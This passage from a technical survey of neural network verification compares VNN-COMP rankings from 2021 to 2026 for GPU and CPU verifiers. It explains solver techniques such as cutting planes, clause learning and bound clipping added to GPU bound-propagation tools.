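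VNN-COMP's results repository gives the scores for one ACAS Xu instance as an example. The property was true. nnenum proved it in 6.4 seconds and scored 12 points, and Venus took 10.5 seconds and scored 11. VeriNet took 41.1 seconds, OVAL 62.5 and α,β-CROWN 64.8, and each scored 10. Marabou and ERAN timed out and scored 0.

Loading software and acquiring a GPU can take several seconds, whereas some ACAS Xu proofs take less than a second. The organisers therefore measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it from that tool's results. α,β-CROWN took 6.1 seconds to start, OVAL 5.1, VeriNet 2.2, nnenum 1.0 and Marabou 0.2.

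The correction for start-up time affected the ranking. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start when it used the GPU and 3.7 when it did not. The organisers at first subtracted the shorter time from all its results, which left about 3.4 seconds of start-up time in every GPU run. ERAN scored 581.1 points on this basis, just behind OVAL's 582.0. With separate corrections for the two modes, it scored 643.4. The order also depended on how the organisers resolved contradictory answers, so they awarded third place to both teams. Brix and colleagues later called the measurement of start-up time flawed and noted that it could dominate the results on easy instances.

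For each benchmark, the organisers converted each tool's points into a percentage of the best tool's points. Negative totals counted as zero, as did benchmarks that a team had not entered. The overall score was the sum of these percentages over eight benchmarks, so the maximum was 800. A ninth benchmark, based on CIFAR-10 networks from 2020, did not count towards the score.

### The ranking

The table shows the top five tools and uses the corrected score for ERAN. The last column gives each tool's score without the speed bonuses.

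| Tool | Machine | Instances solved | Score | Without speed bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 576 | 779.7 | 800 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 536 | 705.0 | 731 |
| ERAN | GPU | 506 | 643.4 | 669 |
| OVAL | GPU | 449 | 581.8 | 593 |
| Marabou | CPU | 364 | 339.0 | 371 |

α,β-CROWN's victory did not depend on the speed bonuses. Without them, it would have had the best score, or tied for it, on all eight benchmarks. Its lead over VeriNet would have been 69 points instead of 75.

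A GPU was not necessary for a good result. VeriNet could use one, but its developers chose the CPU machine, and it still came second, ahead of two of the three best GPU tools. VeriNet combined bound propagation with an LP solver, so its success was not due to the older solver-based methods alone. Marabou, the other CPU tool in the table, also used bound propagation, running DeepPoly before its main search.

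The ranking also depended on how many kinds of network a tool could handle. OVAL used β-CROWN for its bounds, with a tighter relaxation for harder properties, and it solved as many instances as α,β-CROWN on three of the scored benchmarks. But it did not support residual networks or sigmoid activations, so it scored nothing on the residual network benchmark and only 37% on another, in which half the instances used a sigmoid network. OVAL averaged 83% on the seven scored benchmarks it entered. The same percentage on the residual networks would have given it about 665 points, enough for third place but not second.

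The effect was even stronger for nnenum, which entered only three of the scored benchmarks. It had the highest score on ACAS Xu but came eighth overall, with 184.6 points.

Tools also lost points for wrong answers. Marabou solved 34 instances of a benchmark with pooling layers, but the organisers judged another 26 of its answers wrong. Its total there was −2,260 points, which counted as zero. The organisers judged none of the answers from the four tools ranked above it wrong. Tools did not yet have to supply a counterexample when they declared a property false, so the organisers compared the tools' answers with one another. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that disagreed with the others may sometimes have been right.

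### ACAS Xu and the residual networks

The advantage of a GPU depended strongly on the benchmark. ACAS Xu had 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The residual-network benchmark consisted of robustness properties for 72 CIFAR-10 images, each with a limit of five minutes. "Fastest" counts the instances on which a tool received the full speed bonus, including ties.

| Tool | Machine | ACAS Xu: solved | Fastest | Score | Residual networks: solved | Fastest | Score |
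|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | CPU | 185 | 155 | 100% | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | CPU | 185 | 117 | 97.0% | 48 | 29 | 88.0% |
| Marabou | CPU | 183 | 115 | 94.7% | 39 | 0 | 62.6% |
| OVAL | GPU | 185 | 98 | 93.9% | – | – | – |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 185 | 67 | 90.7% | 58 | 12 | 100% |
| ERAN | GPU | 171 | 24 | 78.8% | 43 | 36 | 80.6% |

On ACAS Xu, nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 of the 186 instances. The gap between nnenum's score of 100% and α,β-CROWN's 90.7% therefore came entirely from speed bonuses. An ACAS Xu network has only 50 neurons per hidden layer, and multiplying 50 × 50 matrices uses very little of a V100's capacity. The GPU helps only when a search has many open subproblems to bound together, and many ACAS Xu instances are too easy to produce that many.

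The residual networks were much larger, with 6,244 ReLUs in one and 14,436 in the other. The images were also hard to decide. A strong attack had failed on all of them, and no tool found a counterexample for any. CROWN with fixed slopes could probably have proved about 32 of the 72, judging by its success rate on the full test set. α,β-CROWN proved 58, ten more than VeriNet.

Yet α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool on only 12 of these instances, compared with 29 for VeriNet and 36 for ERAN. VeriNet and ERAN ranked lower but collected more speed bonuses because they were quick on the images they could prove. α,β-CROWN won by proving more of the difficult images. Without the bonuses, VeriNet would have scored 83% instead of 88%, so the bonuses reduced the GPU tool's lead here.

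VeriNet also came close on the unscored benchmark, which contained larger convolutional networks without residual connections, solving 181 instances compared with 190 for α,β-CROWN and 187 for OVAL. OVAL was by far the fastest, with the full speed bonus on 174 instances.

### The weak CPU in the GPU machine

ERAN's developers complained that the GPU machine did not suit their tool. ERAN computes bounds with GPUPoly and then passes an LP or MIP problem to Gurobi, so it needs both a strong GPU and a strong CPU. The competition's GPU machine had only 8 virtual CPUs, so the CPU was the bottleneck.

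ERAN's results are consistent with this complaint. On two benchmarks, it did not use the GPU and ran only on the GPU machine's virtual CPUs, a sixth as many as the CPU machine had. It scored 78.8% on one and 70.1% on the other, two of its three lowest scores. But ERAN had another handicap, double-precision arithmetic that allowed for rounding errors and required four times as many operations.

The weak CPU was also a problem for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which used Gurobi on the CPU to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons in four of the eight scored benchmarks. Its developers found this helpful even so, and expected it to help more with a stronger CPU. α,β-CROWN solved 40 more instances than VeriNet, and 22 of these came from two benchmarks of fully connected digit classifiers on which it used Gurobi. Its lead was therefore not due to GPU bound propagation alone, although the scores do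 not show how many of the 22 instances depended on Gurobi.

Several teams told the organisers that their tools would run faster with both a strong CPU and a strong GPU. Bak and colleagues suggested that future competitions could let teams choose any Amazon machine of roughly the same price.

Bak and colleagues saw significant progress in speed and scale since 2020, based on ACAS Xu and the CIFAR-10 networks used in both years. They could not tell how much of the gain in speed came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware, because the 2020 teams had used their own machines. Some results got worse. In 2020, nnenum solved about 92 of 138 properties on two CIFAR-10 networks, but in 2021 it solved only 75 on a benchmark that included both networks and a third, larger one. The change of machine, the new file formats or different settings could have caused this.

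The 2021 scores do not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware either, because each team ran its tool on only one of the two machines. There is no result for α,β-CROWN with 48 virtual CPUs or for VeriNet with a V100.

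## Cutting planes and clause learning: solver techniques added to GPU verifiers

In 2021, α,β-CROWN ran Gurobi on the CPU to support its search on the GPU. Since then, developers of GPU verifiers have adopted more techniques from MIP and SMT solvers and rewritten most of them as bound propagation.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that tightens a relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that a general-purpose MIP solver could quickly settle some instances on which the best verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without branching. MIP solvers add cuts before they branch, but bound propagation could not use general cuts. The paper's method, GCP-CROWN, allows it to use them.

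### Cuts in the backward pass

The two-input example from earlier sections shows what a cut can do. The function is f = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, and proving that f is positive took a search tree with three leaves. But x₁ is never more than 1, so

h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

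The triangle relaxation allows points that break these limits. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, for instance, it allows h₂ = 1, but the second limit requires h₂ = 0. Adding the two limits gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so f is at least 0.5 and the verifier does not have to split.

GCP-CROWN enforces cuts with multipliers, just as β-CROWN enforces splits. Both brackets below are zero or negative for every input, so for any μ₁ and μ₂ that are at least 0,

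f ≥ f + μ₁(h₁ − x₂ − 1) + μ₂(h₂ + x₂ − 1)

With both multipliers equal to 1, all the variables on the right cancel and leave 0.5.

A general cut can combine neuron inputs z, neuron outputs h and phase variables a from any layers:

p·z + g·h + q·a ≤ r

The phase variables come from the MIP encoding, where a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. A split that requires z ≥ 0 is the cut −z ≤ 0, so β-CROWN is a special case. The terms in z and h only change coefficients that the backward pass already carries. The phase variables need a new rule, because CROWN's upper line comes from eliminating a. Suppose the pass reaches an unstable neuron whose output has the coefficient −c and whose phase variable has the coefficient s. CROWN would replace −ch with −k(z − l), where k = cu/(u − l). GCP-CROWN uses the same expression with

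k = (cu − s)/(u − l), clipped to between 0 and c

and the phase variable drops out, apart from an extra constant when s is very negative. The rule treats each neuron separately, so the matrix products stay the same. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. Because the rule sets k without regard to the other multipliers, even the best values may fall short of the exact LP optimum.

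### A MIP solver that supplies the cuts

GCP-CROWN can use any cut but does not find cuts itself. Zhang and colleagues took them from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, because Gurobi cannot export its cuts. They turned off CPLEX's branching so that it only derives cuts for the original problem, which also hold in every subproblem. Meanwhile, the search runs on the GPU and adds any new cuts in each round. If there are none, it works like β-CROWN, so a slow MIP solver does not delay it. The search handles the easiest subproblems first, leaving the hard ones until CPLEX has found stronger cuts.

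The table compares three methods on the Base, Wide and Deep networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour. It gives the average time and average number of subproblems, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 208,018 (3%) | 78 s, 116,913 (2%) | 5.7 s, 41 (0%) |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | 336 s, 8,523 (3%) | 204 s, 2,030 (0%) | 77 s, 1,364 (0%) |
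| GCP-CROWN with CPLEX cuts | 4.1 s, 2,581 (0%) | 3.0 s, 2,095 (0%) | 3.9 s, 111 (0%) |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 properties. It gained mainly on the few hardest properties, since timeouts account for most of β-CROWN's averages on Base and Wide.

The effect is larger on a harder set of 30 instances from the 2021 competition, which use the same networks. α,β-CROWN verified 11 of them at the competition, Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds verified 15, and GCP-CROWN verified 23 (22 according to the paper's text). On the 72 residual-network instances, the number verified rose from 58 to 63. The competition used a different machine, but Gurobi's result suggests that the relaxation mattered more than the hardware.

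Zhang and colleagues also examined the cuts that CPLEX supplied for 39 hard properties, an average of 1,683 per property. The cuts raised the lower bound by 0.51 on average, from −2.54, and proved four properties without any splits. All 65,647 cuts contained a phase variable, and all but 346 involved more than one layer. Earlier forms of bound propagation could not have used any of them.

### Constraints on several neurons in one layer

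A few months earlier, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) had added a narrower kind of cut to a GPU search in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Their verifier, MN-BaB, uses joint constraints on the inputs and outputs of several neurons in the same layer. In the two-input example, the neuron inputs always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so they cannot both be 2. The joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 captures this limit, which a relaxation that treats each neuron separately misses.

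MN-BaB enforces these constraints with multipliers in the backward pass and also uses the multipliers to choose splits. A large multiplier means the bound depends strongly on its constraint, so MN-BaB gives priority to splitting neurons involved in such constraints. It also divides the expected benefit of a split by the number of operations needed to compute the new bounds.

Ferrari and colleagues tested each part on a residual CIFAR-10 network, using the first 100 test images. Attacks showed that at most 75% of the images could be robust.

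| Branching | Multi-neuron constraints | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 30% | 0.4 s |
| None | yes | 39% | 13.2 s |
| BaBSR's rule | no | 42% | 247 s |
| BaBSR's rule | yes | 47% | 213 s |
| MN-BaB's rules | yes | 55% | 171 s |

The constraints reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but with BaBSR's branching rule they helped verify only five more images. Each subproblem took longer to bound, and difficulty grows so quickly from one image to the next that even a much smaller search tree leads to few new proofs.

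ERAN's older approach, which combines multi-neuron constraints with a partial MIP encoding, still did better on small networks. On a small convolutional digit classifier, ERAN proved 73.2% of images robust, matching the upper bound established by attacks, while β-CROWN proved 71.6% and MN-BaB 71.0%. On a much larger digit classifier, ERAN proved only 0.5% and MN-BaB 19.2%.

### Cuts from settled subproblems

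CPLEX has the same difficulty with size. On networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, it may not return a single cut before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the search itself instead. Suppose the verifier has settled the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

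a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

This cut can exclude real behaviours of the network, unlike an ordinary cut, but only behaviours that the verifier has already proved harmless.

The unmodified cut is useless in an ordinary search tree. If the search split on neuron 1 first, every subproblem on the other side of that split has a₁ = 1 and already satisfies the cut. BICCOS, the method in the paper, therefore tries to shorten each cut. It drops the splits that contributed least to the proof and recomputes the bound without them. If the bound is still high enough, the remaining splits give a stronger cut, and BICCOS repeats the process. For example, if the proof only needs neuron 3 to be inactive, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 3 as active throughout the tree.

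Short cuts are easiest to get from subproblems with few splits, so BICCOS explores the tree level by level. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees with different splits. A cut found in one tree holds in all of them. After a short time, BICCOS keeps the most promising tree and discards the others.

On the large CIFAR-100 networks of the 2024 competition, BICCOS verified 125 instances, compared with 119 for β-CROWN and 119 with CPLEX cuts. On Tiny ImageNet, it verified 140, compared with 135 and 134 for the other two. On CNN-B-Adv, one of the networks used to test semidefinite programming, the share of images proved robust rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. The same group later reran the comparison and found smaller gains. In that rerun, BICCOS verified 121 CIFAR-100 instances, 138 Tiny ImageNet instances and 51% of the images on CNN-B-Adv.

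### Clause learning

SMT solvers record the same kind of information in logical form, as the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". Much of their efficiency comes from learning such clauses from contradictions. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought clause learning into neural network verification with NeuralSAT. DPLL(T) is the standard design of SMT solvers, which combines a search over true-or-false variables with a "theory solver" that checks the arithmetic.

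*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes NeuralSAT's search loop. Each neuron gets a Boolean variable for its phase. NeuralSAT chooses a phase for one neuron and infers which other phases the known clauses force. The theory solver then checks the resulting subproblem with linear bounds and LPs. If no counterexample is possible in that subproblem, NeuralSAT analyses which choices caused the conflict, learns a clause that forbids that combination and backtracks. It can also restart the search from the root and keep the learned clauses. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), NeuralSAT ran on a GPU machine that year and used Gurobi for its LPs. Its developers later added a parallel search.

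A clause and a BICCOS cut can express the same fact, but the cut can take effect earlier. The clause has no effect until all but one of its neurons have a fixed phase. NeuralSAT can then set the last one without computing a bound. The cut also constrains undecided neurons, whose relaxed phase variables can take fractional values. For instance, it rules out a₁ = a₃ = 0.4, so it can tighten the bound before the search splits either neuron. However, each cut adds a multiplier to the backward pass.

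Learned clauses can also be reused across runs. To find the largest perturbation that leaves an image's class unchanged, a user runs the verifier repeatedly with different values of ε. If a combination of phases allows no counterexample for ε = 0.02, it allows none for ε = 0.01 either, since the smaller input set lies inside the larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues store these combinations and pass them to a SAT solver, which uses them in later runs to rule out subproblems and infer further phases. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The technique should work with any branch-and-bound verifier, but the team built it into Marabou, which runs on CPUs, so its benefit for GPU verifiers is unknown.

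Lookahead, another technique from SAT and MIP solvers, has been added to both α,β-CROWN and Marabou. A lookahead search tries several splits, and further splits below them, before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* describes filtered smart branching, α,β-CROWN's usual rule, as a lookahead of depth one. Using depth two for the first five rounds made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on properties that needed a search and let it solve two more instances. In Marabou, lookahead increased the number of solved instances on one benchmark from 30 to 47.

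### Clip-and-Verify

The β-CROWN search reuses most of its hidden-neuron bounds from the root of the tree. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fast way to update them for each subproblem. Bound propagation at the root bounds each hidden neuron by linear functions of the input. The verifier can store these functions and minimise or maximise them again over the smaller set of inputs in each subproblem.

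The linear constraints that define this smaller set are already available. If a split requires z ≥ 0, then z's linear upper bound must be at least 0. The linear bound on the output gives another, because any counterexample must lie where that bound is not positive.

Relaxed clipping uses the constraints to shrink the input box, much as nnenum shrinks its zonotopes. A simple formula gives the new range of each input. But some constraints leave the box unchanged, such as the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 with both inputs between −1 and 1. Complete clipping handles such cases by applying the constraint to each neuron's bound directly. If a neuron's linear lower bound is w·x + b and the constraint is g·x + k ≤ 0, the new lower bound is

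the maximum over β ≥ 0 of min [w·x + b + β(g·x + k)], with the minimum taken over the box

For a neuron with the lower bound x₁ + 2x₂, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 gives

−|1 − β| − |2 − β|

which rises from −3 at β = 0 to −1 for any β between 1 and 2. This is the exact minimum over the inputs that satisfy the constraint. The slope changes only where one of the input coefficients passes through zero, so the program can sort these points and find the best β without gradient steps. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A GPU can do this for many neurons and subproblems in parallel. One round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to 10 simplex iterations, and the errors were similar.

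The first comparison uses benchmarks with few inputs, where α,β-CROWN splits the input set. LSNC concerns the stability of neural controllers, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The times are totals over the verified instances.

| Method | LSNC | ACAS Xu | NN4Sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN: subproblems | 142.3 million | 7.2 million | 4.4 million |
| α,β-CROWN: time | 115 s | 281 s | 1,581 s |
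| Relaxed clipping: subproblems | 66.4 million | 2.6 million | 2.3 million |
| Relaxed clipping: time | 98 s | 150 s | 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping: subproblems | 5.3 million | 1.5 million | 2.1 million |
| Complete clipping: time | 84 s | 169 s | 2,846 s |

On LSNC, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but reduced the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On NN4Sys, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer. It verified one more instance on ACAS Xu and no more on the other two benchmarks. The benefit was clearer on two stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor. α,β-CROWN finished neither within the limit of three days per proof. Complete clipping finished the first in 22 hours and the second in 29, after bounding more than a billion subproblems in each. Relaxed clipping finished only the first, in 58 hours.

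On image classifiers, where the search splits neurons, clipping verified more instances and combined well with cuts. Zhou and colleagues ran all the methods in the next table themselves. The first two benchmarks use small networks, and the other two use the large networks described above.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Base/Wide/Deep | CIFAR-10, residual | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
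| β-CROWN | 20 | 60 | 119 | 135 |
| GCP-CROWN with CPLEX cuts | 25 | 63 | – | – |
| BICCOS | 25 | 63 | 121 | 138 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 63 | 126 | 140 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 64 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 29 | 72 | 168 | 157 |

Clipping and cuts together settled 7 of the 9 instances that β-CROWN had left undecided on the first benchmark, but only 12 of the 49 on CIFAR-100.

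### What still runs on the CPU

These verifiers divide work between the GPU and CPU according to how often they need each result. The GPU computes bounds in batches for every subproblem, of which there can be millions. Finding cuts with a MIP solver suits a CPU for the same reasons as the simplex method, but it needs to happen only once per property because the whole tree can share the cuts.

Whether the CPU work is worthwhile depends on the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues did not test GCP-CROWN on three of the 2021 benchmarks because a MIP solver could directly solve the small fully connected networks in them. BICCOS has an automatic mode that adds CPLEX cuts on small networks and omits them on large ones. NeuralSAT and ERAN also call an external solver, Gurobi. BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify need no external solver on large networks.

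The mixed design also makes GCP-CROWN's proofs depend on CPLEX to produce only valid cuts, because an invalid cut could make a false property look proved. Multipliers are safer to import from a CPU program, because the GPU can compute a valid bound from any non-negative multiplier.

### The same bounds in general optimisation

GEAR (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a solver for nonlinear optimisation, imports some of its multipliers in this way. It applies bound propagation to problems that need not involve a neural network, minimising a function over a box subject to nonlinear constraints. The functions can contain products, quotients, logarithms or sines, and GEAR encloses each operation between linear bounds, as CROWN does with a ReLU.

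Constrained optimisation needs more than verification methods. The minimum of x between 0 and 1 subject to x ≥ 0.5 is 0.5, but a lower bound that ignores the constraint stays at 0 for every box that contains 0, however small. Adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier of 1 gives x + (0.5 − x) = 0.5. GEAR tunes these multipliers with gradient ascent and the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, both in batches on the GPU. An optimiser must also find a good point that satisfies all the constraints, whereas a verifier can stop once its bounds rule out a counterexample.

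On 505 benchmark problems with a 180-second limit, GEAR solved 421, compared with 401 for Gurobi and 364 for SCIP, the best open-source competitor. GEAR ran on a machine with an RTX 5090 GPU, and the other solvers used the machine's 16 CPU threads. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. GEAR also solved 16 problems, all with exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms, that none of the six other global solvers could solve.

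CPU solvers were still faster on easy problems, where the fastest typically took less than a tenth of a second and GEAR took several seconds. They also did better on large structured models, and GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. GEAR relies on the CPU for part of its work. A plain verification pipeline solved none of the 505 problems. Adding preprocessing and other CPU components raised the number solved to 219, and the improved GPU search, tighter relaxations and a new branching rule raised it to 421.

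## The competitions from 2022 to 2026: GPU verifiers at the top

α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021, and its developers have kept adding to it, with BICCOS cuts in 2024 and Clip-and-Verify in 2025. Eleven teams entered in 2022, when MN-BaB, the GPU verifier with multi-neuron constraints, came second and VeriNet third. Seven teams entered in 2023, when Marabou came second on a CPU machine and PyRAT third. PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List and computes its bounds mainly with zonotopes.

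The next three competitions awarded the same points per instance, so their scores are easier to compare. "GPU" and "CPU" in the table refer to the machine each team chose. Each benchmark in the main track has a maximum score of 100.

| Year | Entrants (on GPU machine) | Maximum | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 (4) | 1200 | α,β-CROWN, GPU: 1200.0 | NeuralSAT, GPU: 1113.1 | PyRAT, CPU: 1000.8 | Marabou, CPU: 751.0 |
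| 2025 | 7 (4) | 1600 | α,β-CROWN, GPU: 1566.9 | NeuralSAT, GPU: 1430.2 | PyRAT, CPU: 1228.4 | CORA, GPU: 987.2 |
| 2026 | 13 (10) | 2400 | α,β-CROWN, GPU: 2344.0 | Vibecheck, GPU: 2278.6 | PyRAT, GPU: 1813.6 | NeuralSAT, GPU: 1725.5 |

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives an original and a corrected ranking. The scoring program had misread the format of NeuralSAT's and CORA's results, and NeuralSAT came last in the original ranking with 0 points. The table uses the corrected ranking, which moved PyRAT from second place to third and Marabou from third to fourth.

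The 2025 scores come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They also rescored the tools with a slightly looser check of counterexamples, and the first four places did not change. They write that the best tools "seem to converge" on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. That describes the top two tools of 2024 and 2025 well, but PyRAT came third in both years using zonotopes on a CPU machine.

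### Changes to the rules

In 2021, a team that wanted a GPU had to accept a machine with 8 virtual CPUs instead of 48. By 2024, the organisers offered three machines of equal cost. One was the old GPU machine with a V100. Another had 64 virtual CPUs, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. The third had 32 virtual CPUs, 128 GB of memory and an A10G, a newer GPU with 24 GB of memory.

This third machine largely resolved the complaint that ERAN's developers had made in 2021, because a team that chose a GPU now gave up half the virtual CPUs instead of five-sixths. From 2024 to 2026, 18 entries ran on the A10G machine, 10 on the CPU machine and none on the V100 machine.

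The new machine also makes a team's choice of hardware weaker evidence of what its tool needs. A verifier that runs mostly on the CPU loses less by moving to a GPU machine with 32 virtual CPUs than it would have in 2021. In 2024, the NeVer2 team chose the A10G machine even though it listed only a CPU as its tool's hardware. NeVer2 came last in the corrected ranking.

The organisers had also dropped the speed bonus by 2024. Any correct answer within the time limit now earns 10 points. They still measure start-up times, but only to adjust the limits. These rules removed the disadvantage that slow-starting GPU tools had on easy instances.

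It also means that large gains in speed can leave a score unchanged. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, PyRAT took 5 to 56 seconds each in 2024, including about 3.5 seconds to start. In 2026, after its move to the GPU machine, it took 1 to 3 seconds each, excluding startup. PyRAT's code had also changed, so the GPU may not account for all of the speedup. The time limit was 116 seconds in both years, so PyRAT earned the same 450 points on these instances.

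Speed still matters on harder instances because a faster search can explore more subproblems within the short time limits. The limit is 20 seconds per property for SafeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and 100 seconds for the large image classifiers.

After 2022, the organisers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150, so one mistake now cancels 15 correct answers. Since 2024, they have divided the benchmarks into two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The remaining benchmarks form the extended track, which has its own ranking. The division limits the disadvantage of supporting few kinds of network, which had held back OVAL and nnenum in 2021.

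However, the regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. All 12 from 2024 remained in 2026, some with new instances. The 12 additions included several from the 2024 extended track, among them vision transformers, a simplified object detector and VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A tool that handled only small ReLU networks could therefore compete for a smaller share of the available points in 2026.

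### Tools that moved to GPU machines

The 12 benchmarks that appear in both 2024 and 2026 allow a rough comparison over time. α,β-CROWN had or tied for the best score on all of them in both years, apart from one instance on Tiny ImageNet in 2026, so another tool's score is close to its share of the winner's points. The table shows the sum of these scores for five tools. The 2024 places and scores again come from the corrected ranking.

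| Tool | Machine in 2024, 2025, 2026 | Place in 2024, 2025, 2026 | Score on the 12 benchmarks, 2024 | Same benchmarks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | CPU, CPU, GPU | 3, 3, 3 | 1000.8 | 1109.8 |
| NNV | CPU, GPU, GPU | 6, 5, 5 | 530.0 | 872.7 |
| CORA | GPU, GPU, GPU | 7, 4, 6 | 439.5 | 769.5 |
| nnenum | CPU, CPU, CPU | 5, 6, 11 | 572.5 | 420.3 |
| Marabou | CPU, –, – | 4, –, – | 751.0 | – |

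PyRAT could already use a GPU in 2024, when its developers described a search that splits ReLU neurons "in conjunction with fast GPU computation", but they chose the CPU machine that year and the next. After switching to the GPU machine in 2026, PyRAT stayed in third place but narrowed the winner's lead on the shared benchmarks. It solved 119 of 200 instances on the CIFAR-100 networks, up from 92 in 2024, and 110 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet, up from 79. Its largest gain was on NN4Sys, where it went from 53 instances to 163 out of 194.

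In 2024, PyRAT proved 67 properties on CIFAR-100 and 48 on Tiny ImageNet without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN proved 117 and 131 with one. A CPU verifier could handle image classifiers with millions of parameters within 100 seconds per property, but it proved far fewer of the difficult properties.

CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, used the GPU machine in all three years, so the 330-point rise in its score on the shared benchmarks came from better use of the GPU and a better search. In 2024, its developers relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets. For 2025, they switched to ordinary zonotopes and ran all operations in batches on the GPU. They also started splitting inputs and neurons at the same time and repeatedly shrinking the input set around the inputs that might violate the property.

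CORA placed sixth in 2026 but did well on the networks it could handle. It solved instances on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, with an average score of 81%. It also entered the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks but solved no instances on either.

NNV gained even more on the shared benchmarks, but we can learn little about GPU bound propagation from its move to a GPU machine. NNV is another MATLAB tool, developed at Vanderbilt University, and uses star sets, as nnenum does. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV runs all its methods on the CPU except one based on conformal prediction. This technique runs the network on sampled inputs and derives a range that should contain the output for a new input with a chosen probability. It scales to larger networks than star sets do, but it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

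NNV solved no CIFAR-100 instances in 2024. In 2026, it declared 93 properties true, more than PyRAT's 88. The published results do not show which of NNV's methods produced these answers. If many came from the probabilistic method, they are weaker than proofs, although the scoring treats them alike. Much of NNV's other progress was unrelated to large networks. It gained 100 points on LinearizeNN, a benchmark of aircraft taxiing controllers that it had skipped in 2024, and 53 on SafeNLP.

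### Tools that stayed on CPUs or left

Marabou was the strongest tool without GPU code in this period, but its team did not enter in 2025 or 2026. In its last appearance, it did well on small networks and poorly on large ones. It solved 156 of 180 instances on fully connected image classifiers, only two fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it found 73 counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

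VeriNet, which placed second in 2021 and third in 2022, did not enter any of the last three competitions. Marabou has also stopped competing. GPU tools might dominate the top of the ranking less if both were still taking part.

nnenum entered all three competitions from 2024 to 2026. It remained on the CPU machine and fell from fifth place to eleventh. The longer list of benchmarks explains part of the fall, since nnenum earned only 69 of the 1,200 points available on the 12 additional ones. Penalties for wrong answers on SafeNLP cost it another 75 points. Without any penalties it would have scored about 617 instead of 489, and would still have been eleventh.

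Some of nnenum's results got worse, independently of its ranking. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, it took at most 3.3 seconds each in 2024 but up to 77.5 seconds in 2026 on the same type of machine. Its developers had changed how it handles convolutional layers and added some support for residual connections, so the software is a more likely cause than the hardware. On a benchmark of image generators, it solved 1 of 21 instances in 2026, compared with 17 in 2024.

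nnenum had earlier done surprisingly well on the largest network in the competition. On VGGNet16 in 2024, it proved 13 of 18 properties, while PyRAT proved 10 and NeuralSAT 6. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A verifier that follows sets of inputs can exploit a change to one pixel, because the set has only one dimension however large the network is. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, but the last four took it between 1,009 and 1,092 seconds each. nnenum solved nothing on this benchmark in 2026.

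### The 2026 ranking

Eleven teams submitted 13 tools in 2026, since Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University entered two each. The regular track had 3,373 instances, almost a third of them from SafeNLP. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, Vibecheck 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. In the extended track, which had six benchmarks, α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

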